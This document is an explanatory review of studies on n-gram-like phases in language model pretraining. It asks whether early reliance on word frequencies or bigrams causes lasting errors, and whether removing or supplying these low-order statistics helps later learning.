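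The 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues tested offers a partial check on the hypothesis, although its counts come from news text. It scored below chance on at least seven of the 12 sets, as the hypothesis predicts, but between 56% and 61% on three others. The table gives its accuracy on four of the seven below-chance sets.

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable version | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | Humans |
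|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia wasn't fun to talk to. | … unlikely to talk to. | 33 | 34 | 45 | 72 | 75 |
| Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should ever grin. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 98 |
| Nina has learned who most men sound like. | … that most men sound like. | 18 | 43 | 42 | 56 | 77 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | … who criticized Karen. | 40 | 46 | 38 | 37 | 78 |

By contrast, on at least five of the nine sets where the OPT model recovered, the 5-gram model scored between 44% and 57%, so counts of short strings didn't strongly favor either answer. This suggests that an early error lasts when the counts strongly support it. A set on ellipsis is an exception, because the 5-gram model scored only 23% on it and the OPT model still recovered.

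One of the hypothesis's two failures involved sentences like "Carlos said that Lori helped him", where the unacceptable version ends in "himself". The 5-gram model got 95% of such pairs right and GPT-2 got 99%, but the OPT model favoured the unacceptable sentences throughout. Since the 5-gram model did well on these pairs, the OPT model's error wasn't a bigram habit.

### Stuck, or not finished?

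The OPT model was trained only briefly, and its accuracy on BLiMP was lower than that of every other system in the table, including the 5-gram model. The analysis stops at step 30,800, before the end of the planned 32,000-step learning rate warmup. There was only one run, so nobody knows whether a model trained with another random seed would get the same sets wrong.

Manna and colleagues place the critical period at about steps 5,000 to 7,000, when most of the model's preferences seem to settle, but their dates for individual sets are more scattered. They dated each set's largest shift by finding the checkpoint where the average perplexity gap before it differs most from the average after it. For 18 of the 23 sets that were still wrong at the end, this checkpoint is at step 2,300 or earlier. For the set that contains "irritating" and "about", the main example of an early error, it comes later,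 at step 13,000, or step 9,750 by their second method.

The table suggests that more data can overcome many of these errors. The LSTM and Transformer-XL, an earlier transformer, were trained on 83 and 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and did little better than the 5-gram model on most of the four sets. GPT-2, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, scored well above chance on the first two sets but showed no improvement on the last.

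GPT-2 was also larger, at 774 million parameters, but size seems to matter less than data here. Warstadt and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 trained on the same text, from 117 million parameters (about the size of the OPT model) to 1.6 billion. Accuracy hardly varied with size, either overall or within each of BLiMP's 12 categories.

Slow progress on a small corpus can be a poor guide to progress on a large one. On sentences with words such as "ever", which need a negative or a question to license them, Transformer-XL gained only 0.55 points for each doubling of its training text. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would have raised its score from 55.2% to about 59%, which would make the error look close to permanent. GPT-2 scored 78.9%, though the two models differ in more than the size of their training text.

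### Choosing the more familiar country

The second study tracks a habit that models mostly lose. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France is mentioned 211.5 million times in the training corpus and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country will answer "France", and so will one that always picks the first country listed.

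They presented every pair in both orders and, at each checkpoint, fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choice:

log-odds of choosing the first name = a + b · log(mentions of first / mentions of second) + c · log(area of first / area of second)

The constant a captures any preference for the first or second position. Each term's importance is how many percentage points of accuracy the regression loses without it.

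The controlled experiments used 12-layer models trained for two passes over about a billion tokens. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues mixed in artificial sentences that state correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models went through three phases. At first, frequency was the best predictor of their choices, with its influence peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. Position then became the best predictor. From about step 2,500, the countries' true areas began to affect the models' choices.

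The amount of artificial text did not affect the frequency phase, but it did affect what followed. With none, or with 0.01%, the models then relied on position until the end of training. With 1%, they went directly from relying on frequency to answering correctly. These models also did well on pairs of countries left out of the artificial text, so they had not just memorised each comparison.

### Making every country equally common

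Chan and colleagues tested whether the skewed frequencies of names cause the first phase by changing those frequencies. Names in ordinary text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The most common country in the ordinary training text had 165,998 mentions, and the rarest had 26. The researchers selected passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, and did the same for the artificial sentences. This gave four combinations of skewed and balanced data.

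Equalising the ordinary text made the frequency phase much weaker for questions about area and about economic output, and equalising both kinds of text nearly removed it. For questions about which of two people was born more recently, the artificial sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions most people so rarely. The conference abstract of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* puts the result more strongly, stating that the first phase "disappears". (It also gives the models 124 million parameters, where the full paper gives 163 million.)

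This is good evidence that skewed frequencies produce the frequency phase, but weaker evidence that removing the phase improves learning. True area became important earliest, and reached its highest importance, when both kinds of text were equalised. But the paper reports importance for these runs, not final accuracy, and importance can rise even if the model's answers stay the same.

This happens because larger countries also tend to get more mentions. The correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62. If both roughly follow bell curves, the more-mentioned country is the larger one in

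1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 71%

of pairs. Consider a model that always answers correctly. The full regression predicts all its choices. Without the area term, the regression can still use mentions and get 71% right, so area has an importance of 29 points. If every country is equally common, mentions predict nothing, accuracy without area falls to 50%, and the importance of area becomes 50 points. The model has not changed at all.

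Equalising the text also gives the model far more training data on rarely mentioned countries, which would help it learn their areas whether or not it ever had a frequency habit. It also changes the subject matter, and Chan and colleagues note that this may mean dropping passages about American politics and adding ones about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

### The same phases in OLMo-2

OLMo-2 is a family of language models whose makers released the training data and checkpoints, so Chan and colleagues could look for the same phases in models trained without artificial comparisons. They found that models of all four sizes relied first on frequency and then on position, but only the two larger models went on to compare areas. The table shows accuracy on the country-area question during the main stage of training.

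| Parameters | After 17 billion tokens | Lowest point | End of stage | When true area took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.9% | 44.3% | 60.9% | never |
| 7 billion | 68.0% | 45.9% | 64.7% | never |
| 13 billion | 68.2% | 53.4% | 74.4% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 61.5% | 54.3% | 84.5% | about 400 billion tokens |

The two smaller models ended up slightly less accurate than they were after 17 billion tokens. Choosing by frequency works fairly well on this question, while choosing by position does no better than chance because each pair appears in both orders. A model can therefore lose an early habit without replacing it with anything better.

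Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so early knowledge of the right answers would not produce this pattern. Because the first public checkpoints come after several billion tokens, the researchers also retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from the start. Frequency was already the best predictor by step 200 in seven of the nine comparisons.

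### Why one habit fades and the other lasts

Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The OPT model and the small comparison models all had 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, but the OPT model kept its errors while the comparison models left the frequency phase quickly. Size did matter for the next step, since only the larger OLMo-2 models learned to compare areas from ordinary text.

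The OPT model had processed about a billion tokens by step 30,800, while the comparison models were past their frequency phase after about 260 million, so less training doesn't explain the difference. More training text might correct many of the OPT model's errors, as GPT-2's scores suggest, but something must make a bigram preference harder for training to remove than a preference for common names.

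The most likely reason is that "about" is far more common than "irritating" after "is" in the training text, so a network that expects it usually predicts well. Only the end of the sentence can correct the error, and sentences that do so are rare. By contrast, always expecting "France" where a country's name is due gives poor predictions in most passages, because the right name depends on the topic. Ordinary text can therefore weaken the frequency habit on its own, as it did in the runs with no artificial comparisons, but reaching the right answer still took either direct examples or a much larger model.

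The contrast also comes partly from how the errors are measured. Manna and colleagues classify each set by which kind of sentence the model favours, so a set counts as stuck even if the wrong preference has shrunk to almost nothing. Chan and colleagues measure how much frequency matters compared with other influences, so a habit can seem gone while some of it remains. Late in training, their small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name, and they write that training reduced the frequency heuristic but never fully eliminated it.

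Finished models show the same remnant. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on pairs chosen so that the more popular name was right exactly half the time. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the more popular name was right. The order of the names had a larger effect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar bias in 22 models on multiple-choice questions that included a well-known but wrong option.

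### An early cause or a standing pull?

A lasting error that matches an early habit can have two explanations. The early phase may have shaped the network in a way that later training can't easily undo, in which case a network that skipped the phase and then trained on the same text would not make the error. Alternatively, the text may favour the wrong answer throughout training. Any network that gave short strings too much weight would then make the error, even if it had skipped the early phase.

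The Bigram Hypothesis attributes lasting errors to early training, but its successful predictions fit equally well with bigram statistics influencing the model throughout training. The bigram counts that mislead the model at step 1,000 are still in the corpus at step 30,000. A 5-gram model, which only counts and so has no early phase, makes many of the same errors. The nine sets that recovered also show that starting out wrong is not enough to cause lasting errors.

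The comparison study can't separate the explanations either, because Chan and colleagues equalised the names throughout training, which removed both the early phase and the ongoing pull. Their other results give little sign that models get stuck in the frequency phase, since models of every size left it.

Lehmann and colleagues provide some further evidence against lasting damage. They asked each model to compare two quantities, such as the lengths of two rivers, and also to give the figure for each. The model's figures would have given better answers than its direct comparisons. The smallest models seemed to take a shortcut, as their choices were easier to predict from popularity, order and word associations than from their own figures. When allowed to reason step by step before answering, models of all sizes used their figures more consistently. The shortcut had evidently not stopped the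 models from learning the facts, and changing the prompt weakened it.

The grammatical errors, for which the model has no stored figure to use, could still have an early cause. Researchers could test this by training one group of models on text with the misleading frequencies equalised, then switching to natural text. A second group would get the natural text first and the equalised text afterwards. If the early phase causes the errors, the first group should end up with fewer of them than models trained on natural text throughout. If the errors instead depend on the current training text, they should appear in the first group once the natural text returns and fade in the second once it is removed.

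## Does taking away low-order statistics early help or harm later learning?

Taking away low-order statistics speeds up later learning in one small artificial task, but there is no good evidence that it helps ordinary language models. In the closest test on real text, researchers discouraged translation models from predicting by word frequency early in training, and the models ended up no better or slightly worse. Supplying these statistics has worked better. Several groups have given networks word frequencies or n-gram information directly, and most of their models learned faster or made better predictions.

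Forbidding a statistic is easy to confuse with supplying it, because both can save the network from having to learn it. A network that can't use word frequencies has to predict without them, while one that starts with them can use them from the first step. So if supplying frequencies helps, that isn't evidence that frequencies are harmful. Suppressing syntactic attention is a third kind of intervention, which leaves every word frequency and word pair in the training data.

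### Sequences in which frequencies are useless

The best evidence that a simple statistic can hinder later learning comes from Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of 100 symbols from an alphabet of two or three. Each sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one, so each sequence had its own bigram model.

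Because the probabilities change with every sequence, the network can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the symbols it has already seen. The best estimate is almost a plain bigram count. If the current symbol is i and the alphabet has k symbols, then

P(j follows i) = (times j has followed i so far + 1) / (times anything has followed i so far + k)

A cruder strategy is to predict the symbols that have been common in the sequence, regardless of the current symbol. The network learned this unigram strategy soon after training began, then improved only slightly for a long time. Its loss then dropped suddenly as it formed an induction head and switched to bigram counts.

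Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram strategy was a useful step or a distraction by varying how much symbol frequencies help with prediction. Three chains with two symbols, A and B, illustrate this. The losses are for a predictor that already knows the chain's probabilities.

| Chance of A after A | Chance of A after B | Share of As | Loss using frequencies (bits) | Loss using pairs (bits) |
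|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 |

In the top chain, the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, so a model can learn only the symbol frequencies. In the bottom chain, A and B are equally common, so their frequencies don't help predict the next symbol, but it is usually easy to guess from the current one.

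The researchers trained networks on mixtures of chains ranging from one extreme to the other and tested them all on the original mixture. Networks trained on chains with uninformative frequencies learned much faster and skipped the long plateau. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't quantify the speed-up. Networks trained on the original mixture also ended up predicting almost as well as possible, so the frequencies delayed the bigram solution but didn't prevent it.

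Balancing the chains changes more than the frequencies, however. It also makes pairs more informative. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, switching from frequencies to pairs saves about 0.12 bits per symbol on average in the original mixture and about 0.28 bits in exactly balanced chains. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from a stronger bigram signal instead of the missing distraction. (The chains in the experiment were only roughly balanced. The two probabilities could differ from perfect balance by up to 0.2, so a chain might have 0.9 and 0.3 in the table's first two columns, which makes 75% of its symbols As.)

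A calculation on a simplified model supports the idea that the unigram strategy is a distraction. The model has one weight for each distance its first layer can look back. The unigram strategy needs only the weight on the current symbol, and the bigram strategy needs only the weight on the previous one. When all the weights start out equal, the first step of gradient descent on ordinary two-symbol chains increases the weight on the current symbol most, which favours the unigram strategy. This effect disappears on exactly balanced chains. But the simplified model spent little or no time using the unigram strategy even on ordinary chains, so the calculation may not fully explain the transformer's plateau.

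The result may not apply to the early phases of language model training. In this task, the two strategies compete for the same attention weights. Language models can learn overall word frequencies without attention, so learning them need not compete with forming an induction head. Edelman and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues in which simple partial solutions speed up later learning.

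The experiment also doesn't show that the frequencies have to be missing at the start, because each network trained on the same mixture throughout, as in Chan and colleagues' runs with equalised names. Edelman and colleagues proved that their simplified model can reach the bigram solution in two steps of gradient descent, with ordinary chains in the first step and balanced ones in the second.

### Starting with the word frequencies

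Supplying word frequencies is simple, because the output bias can hold them. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, set each token's bias to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data before training began. The model's predictions are then a product of two parts:

P(w | context) ∝ frequency of w × exp(u(w) · h)

The second part depends on the context through the vector h. The first part already accounts for how common a word is, so the second can mostly model how the context changes that word's probability.

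They tested this on machine translation with transformers. The main results cover six datasets, with five random seeds each. They used BLEU, which scores a translation by the n-grams it shares with a human one. On five of the six datasets, the models that started with word frequencies reached higher scores earlier, measured over the first 20,000 updates. On five of the six, their final scores were also at least as good as those of models that started with biases of zero or had no biases.

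Some models that started with word frequencies in their biases also ended up better, which is harder to explain than their faster start. Meister and colleagues suggest that the early steps of training may have a lasting influence, or that the model has more capacity left for other things. Their measurements fit the second explanation. In ordinary models, biases that started at zero hardly moved during training, so these models must have stored word frequencies in other parameters. When the researchers removed the biases from a trained model that had started with word frequencies, it gave correct words higher probabilities when they were rare than when they were common. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so the context-dependent part of the model had evidently not learned to favor common words.

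### Adding the predictions of a 5-gram model

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, supplied much more. They built an ordinary 5-gram model by counting and trained a neural network to correct its predictions:

score of w = network's score for w + α · ln P(w | last four tokens)

The probability on the right comes from a fixed 5-gram model, and α sets its weight. Where the 5-gram model already predicts the next word well, the loss is small and the network has little to learn. The network therefore gets most of its training signal from words that are hard to predict from the few words before them.

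Training a GPT-2-style network alongside a 5-gram model, so that the network learned to correct it, lowered the network's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 22.2 to 21.3, a gain of about 0.06 bits per word. The same method lowered a stronger network's perplexity from 18.9 to 18.2. The 5-gram model helped only when the network trained alongside it. On its own, it had a perplexity of 116.4, and averaging its probabilities with those of the GPT-2-style network gave 60.2.

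These gains were measured on the combined system, which still includes the 5-gram model at the end of training, so they don't show that the network itself learned more. A machine translation variant is more informative because the network ends up predicting alone. Li and colleagues reduced α steadily from the start of training until it reached zero at step 10,000. The average BLEU score on four small datasets was 33.32 for an ordinary transformer, 33.79 with permanent 5-gram support and 33.97 with temporary support.

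They conclude that, in translation, n-gram information matters most early in training and may be a hindrance later. But the differences are small, and the results table has no margins of error. They write that temporary support was best for every language pair, but in the table it scored 37.07 for English to Spanish, against 37.27 for permanent support. In summarisation, permanent support worked better. On a larger translation dataset, the method gained only 0.15 BLEU points.

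Networks did slightly better when a 5-gram model shaped their predictions for only the first 10,000 steps than when they had no such support. This is some evidence against the idea that early n-gram-like behaviour sets a network on the wrong path. But the network's own part of the score learned to correct the 5-gram model rather than to imitate it, so its early training differed from an ordinary n-gram-like phase.

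### N-gram memories in large models

The largest experiment, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, 2026), gives the network a memory for n-grams and lets it learn what to store there. The memory, called Engram, uses the last two and the last three tokens as addresses in a large table of vectors. These are the contexts that a 3-gram and a 4-gram model would use. There are far too many possible strings for each to have its own address, so some share one.

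The vector that comes out of the table is the same wherever the string occurs, so the network has to decide whether it fits the context. It derives a key k and a value v from the retrieved vector and compares the key with its current vector h. After rescaling both,

gate = σ(h · k / √d), and the memory adds gate × v

Here d is the length of the vectors, and σ is an S-shaped function that gives a number between 0 and 1. A retrieved vector that doesn't suit the context gets a gate near zero and has little effect.

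A network without a memory has to recompute the meaning of a familiar string each time it appears. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example in which a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at the last word represents only Wales, the country, in the first three layers, but represents Diana by the sixth.

The two models compared each had 26.7 billion parameters and was trained on 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. One model had 72 experts. The other had 55 and used the parameters this saved for its memory. Both used the same amount of computation per token.

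The model with the memory had a final loss of 1.622, compared with 1.634 for the model without it, and reached 1.634 after about 46,000 steps instead of 50,000. The difference of 0.012 raises the typical probability of the correct token by only about 1%. Some test scores improved much more. For example, accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 50.9% to 55.9%.

The memory also seems to have freed the attention heads to handle longer distances. After further training on long texts, the models had to find several pieces of information hidden in a long document. The model with the memory scored 97.0% and the other 84.2%, even when Cheng and colleagues started the long-text training from the checkpoint at step 46,000, where the two models had the same loss. But from the same checkpoint, the model with the memory did slightly worse at finding a single item, scoring 97.6% to the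 other's 100%.

The lookup also let the model form similar vectors in fewer layers. Vectors in layer 5 of the model with the memory most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it. In tests on a smaller model, a single memory worked best in the second layer and was less useful in deeper ones, which is consistent with it replacing work that early layers normally do.

These results make it plausible that storing local patterns takes up capacity that a network could use for other things. They don't show that learning such patterns early is harmful, because the memory makes n-gram information easier to use. Nor do they show whether the rest of the network still goes through n-gram-like phases. In smaller experiments, loss was lowest when the memory held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and rose again when the memory replaced too many experts.

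Other developers have built similar memories into models such as LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Next, according to *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Both models learned their n-gram vectors together with the rest of their parameters. To test the effect of adding the memory later, Hu and colleagues added an Engram-style memory to Qwen3-0.6B, an already trained model with 600 million parameters. They then trained the model and the memory on questions about telecommunications and some general data.

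Accuracy on the English telecommunications test was 42.0% with the memory and 36.6% after the same training without it. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 48.3% before the extra training, 42.2% after training with the memory, and 48.9% after ordinary training. The abstract's claim that the original network kept its general ability refers to tests with the memory removed. An n-gram memory can therefore hurt general performance, at least when the rest of the network wasn't trained with it from the start.

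### Penalising frequency predictions

Meister and colleagues also tried the opposite of their main method. They suspected that learning word frequencies early might be the root cause of models' later preference for common words. To test this, they changed the loss for the initial steps of training:

loss = KL(text, model) − λ · KL(unigram, model)

The first term is the ordinary loss, apart from a constant. The second rewards the model for moving away from the unigram distribution. After the initial steps, training returned to the ordinary loss.

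At convergence, the models that started with the penalty were no better than ordinary ones, and some were worse. Results were similar on text from sources outside the training data, where relying less on word frequencies might have helped. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that penalizing reliance on a low-order statistic early in training doesn't help.

The penalty is a blunt one, though. Leaving out constants, the loss equals

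− Σ [P(w | text) − λ · P(w)] · ln Q(w), summed over all tokens w

where P(w) is the frequency of w and Q(w) is the model's probability for it. If λ · P(w) is larger than P(w | text), the bracket is negative, and the loss keeps falling without limit as Q(w) approaches zero. The model can therefore earn a large reward just by treating common words as impossible wherever they don't come next. That is a bad habit in itself, and the model has to unlearn it when the ordinary loss returns. A milder way of discouraging frequency predictions might do less damage.

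### Training alongside a weak model

A less direct method is to train the main model together with a deliberately weak one that has learned only shortcuts. The two models' scores are added during training, as in the work of Li and colleagues, but here the weak model is removed before testing, which leaves the main model without the statistics it supplied.

Suppose a bigram model makes "is" nine times as likely as "are" after "cabinet". The main model then gains little from learning that preference, because the combined prediction already includes it. If the main model is still neutral, the combined probability of "is" is 0.9. The gradient for the correct word's score then has a size of 0.1 when that word is "is", and 0.9 when it is "are", as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The rare sentence, in which grammar matters, therefore produces a gradient nine times as large.

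The harm appears when the weak model is removed. The table uses invented numbers to show what the main model would learn if the combined odds were exactly right.

| Text before the verb | Correct odds of "is" to "are" | Main model's odds without the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| the keys to the cabinet | 1 to 99 | 1 to 891 |
| cabinet (subject unknown) | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

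The main model chooses the right verb in both full sentences, but its probabilities are wrong in all three cases, and in the last its choice is no better than chance. The method usually makes probabilities less accurate on ordinary test data, where the shortcut is right more often than not. The translation models of Meister and colleagues show the same effect on real text: with the frequency biases removed, the rest of the model gave common words too little probability.

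Such a tradeoff can be worthwhile for a classifier that has to work on unusual examples, but it is harder to justify for a language model, because n-gram statistics are part of the distribution the model has to predict.

### Changing the order of the training data

A curriculum changes only the order of the training data. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens from The Pile. They sorted samples of 2,048 tokens by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are in everyday English, or by the variety of verbs. They compared each order with a random one in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, but at one billion parameters they tested only the verb-variety order and the random one.

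The curricula didn't produce new phases. Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint of the smallest models and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. With five states, all four orders showed the same transitions between states but spent different lengths of time in each. These states describe the weights and are not unigram or bigram stages. They fitted all the orders together, which makes shared states easier to find, but the fit could still have shown different transitions for different orders.

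The frequency curriculum comes closest to withholding common words, because it starts with samples whose words are rare in everyday English. But much of this early text is code and structured data, which has its own low-order statistics. At the end of training, models with this curriculum scored about 14 points lower on average than models with random order on BLiMP's tests of phrases like "at most". The verb curriculum raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but it didn't help models with 410 million parameters on those questions. Reversing the order of the verb curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage.

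Small models trained in random order eventually got worse at prediction, and the curricula seemed to make late training more stable. These differences had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters. Sorting the data also changed which sources the models saw at each point in training, so Elgaar and Amiri can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the subject matter.

### Teaching structure before words

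Researchers can also train a network on something other than language first, instead of reordering text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) started with about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, the network has to derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They made copies of each derivation with the symbols renamed at random, so the network couldn't rely on particular symbols occurring together.

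They then replaced the network's token vectors and output layer with random ones for English, and trained the 254-million-parameter network on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Its earlier training could not have given it any English word frequencies or word pairs, but might have left it with a tendency to track relations between distant symbols.

The benefit of the logic training depended on the measure. On 17 tasks such as forming words and answering questions about a passage, the network with this training reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a network with a random start. It finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the random start. Final perplexity hardly differed, at 11.074 with the logic training and 11.183 without it. Accuracy on BLiMP was also similar for both, levelling off at around 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion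 tokens.

The 17 tasks may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one of their networks reached 80%. Training first on nested brackets gave the same final perplexity as training first on logic but a lower task average, 80.3%, so the kind of structure seems to matter. The researchers didn't remove any n-grams from the English text or compare the networks' predictions with n-gram predictions. The gain could come from better attention patterns at the start, without any change in how the network learns word statistics.

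*Unraveling Syntax* (2026) tests a similar idea with artificial languages. Its grammars consist of smaller grammars, called subgrammars, much as English sentences contain noun phrases that have rules of their own. Training on a subgrammar first improved final performance only if the model was tiny relative to the grammar, but it consistently gave the model internal representations that better matched the grammar's structure.

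The same study found that models learn subgrammars in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first. This is unsurprising because the loss on the whole language breaks down linearly into the losses on its subgrammars, so a model can reduce several of them at the same time. For example, it can start learning sentences before it has finished learning the noun phrases they contain.

Learning subgrammars in parallel is compatible with n-gram-like phases. Each subgrammar has its own frequent symbols, common pairs and longer patterns, so a model could begin with the low-order statistics of all of them at once. Learning one subgrammar need not delay learning another, because they are different parts of the same language, whereas the unigram and bigram strategies in the Markov chain task are competing ways to predict the same symbol. This suggests that removing a simple statistic is most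 likely to speed up learning when the statistic supports a strategy that competes with the one to be learned.

### Real pretraining and small tasks

None of these experiments forbids a low-order statistic during large-scale pretraining. Edelman and colleagues did so in a tiny synthetic task, and Meister and colleagues did so in translation models, which they trained to convergence. The pretraining results come from supplying n-gram memory, reordering text or starting with logic. Of these, only the small models of Elgaar and Amiri clearly trained long enough to stop improving. Engram's advantage was measured at a fixed budget of 262 billion tokens, and the logic-trained network was still improving on its 17 tasks when training ended.

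| Study | Intervention | Setting | Learning speed | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Makes frequencies uninformative | Small synthetic task | Much faster | Ordinary training also ends near the optimum |
| Meister and colleagues | Penalises frequency predictions early | Translation, at convergence | Not reported | Equal or worse |
| Meister and colleagues | Supplies word frequencies | Translation, at convergence | Faster on 5 of 6 datasets | Equal or better on 5 of 6 |
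| Li and colleagues | Supplies 5-gram predictions | Language modelling on about 100 million tokens | Not reported | Perplexity 21.3, against 22.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues (Engram) | Supplies an n-gram memory | Real pretraining, fixed budget | Same loss in 8% fewer steps | Loss 1.622, against 1.634 |
| Hu and colleagues | Adds an n-gram memory late | Further training of a finished model | Lower training loss | Better on telecommunications, worse on general tests |
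| Elgaar and Amiri | Reorders the text | Real pretraining, small models past their best | Same phases, different durations | Mixed, with little difference by 410 million parameters |
| Cheng and colleagues (logic) | Trains on derivations first | Real pretraining, fixed budget | 36 billion fewer tokens to reach 80% on selected tasks | Better on those tasks, similar on BLiMP |
| *Unraveling Syntax* | Trains on a subgrammar first | Small synthetic task | Not reported | Better only for tiny models |
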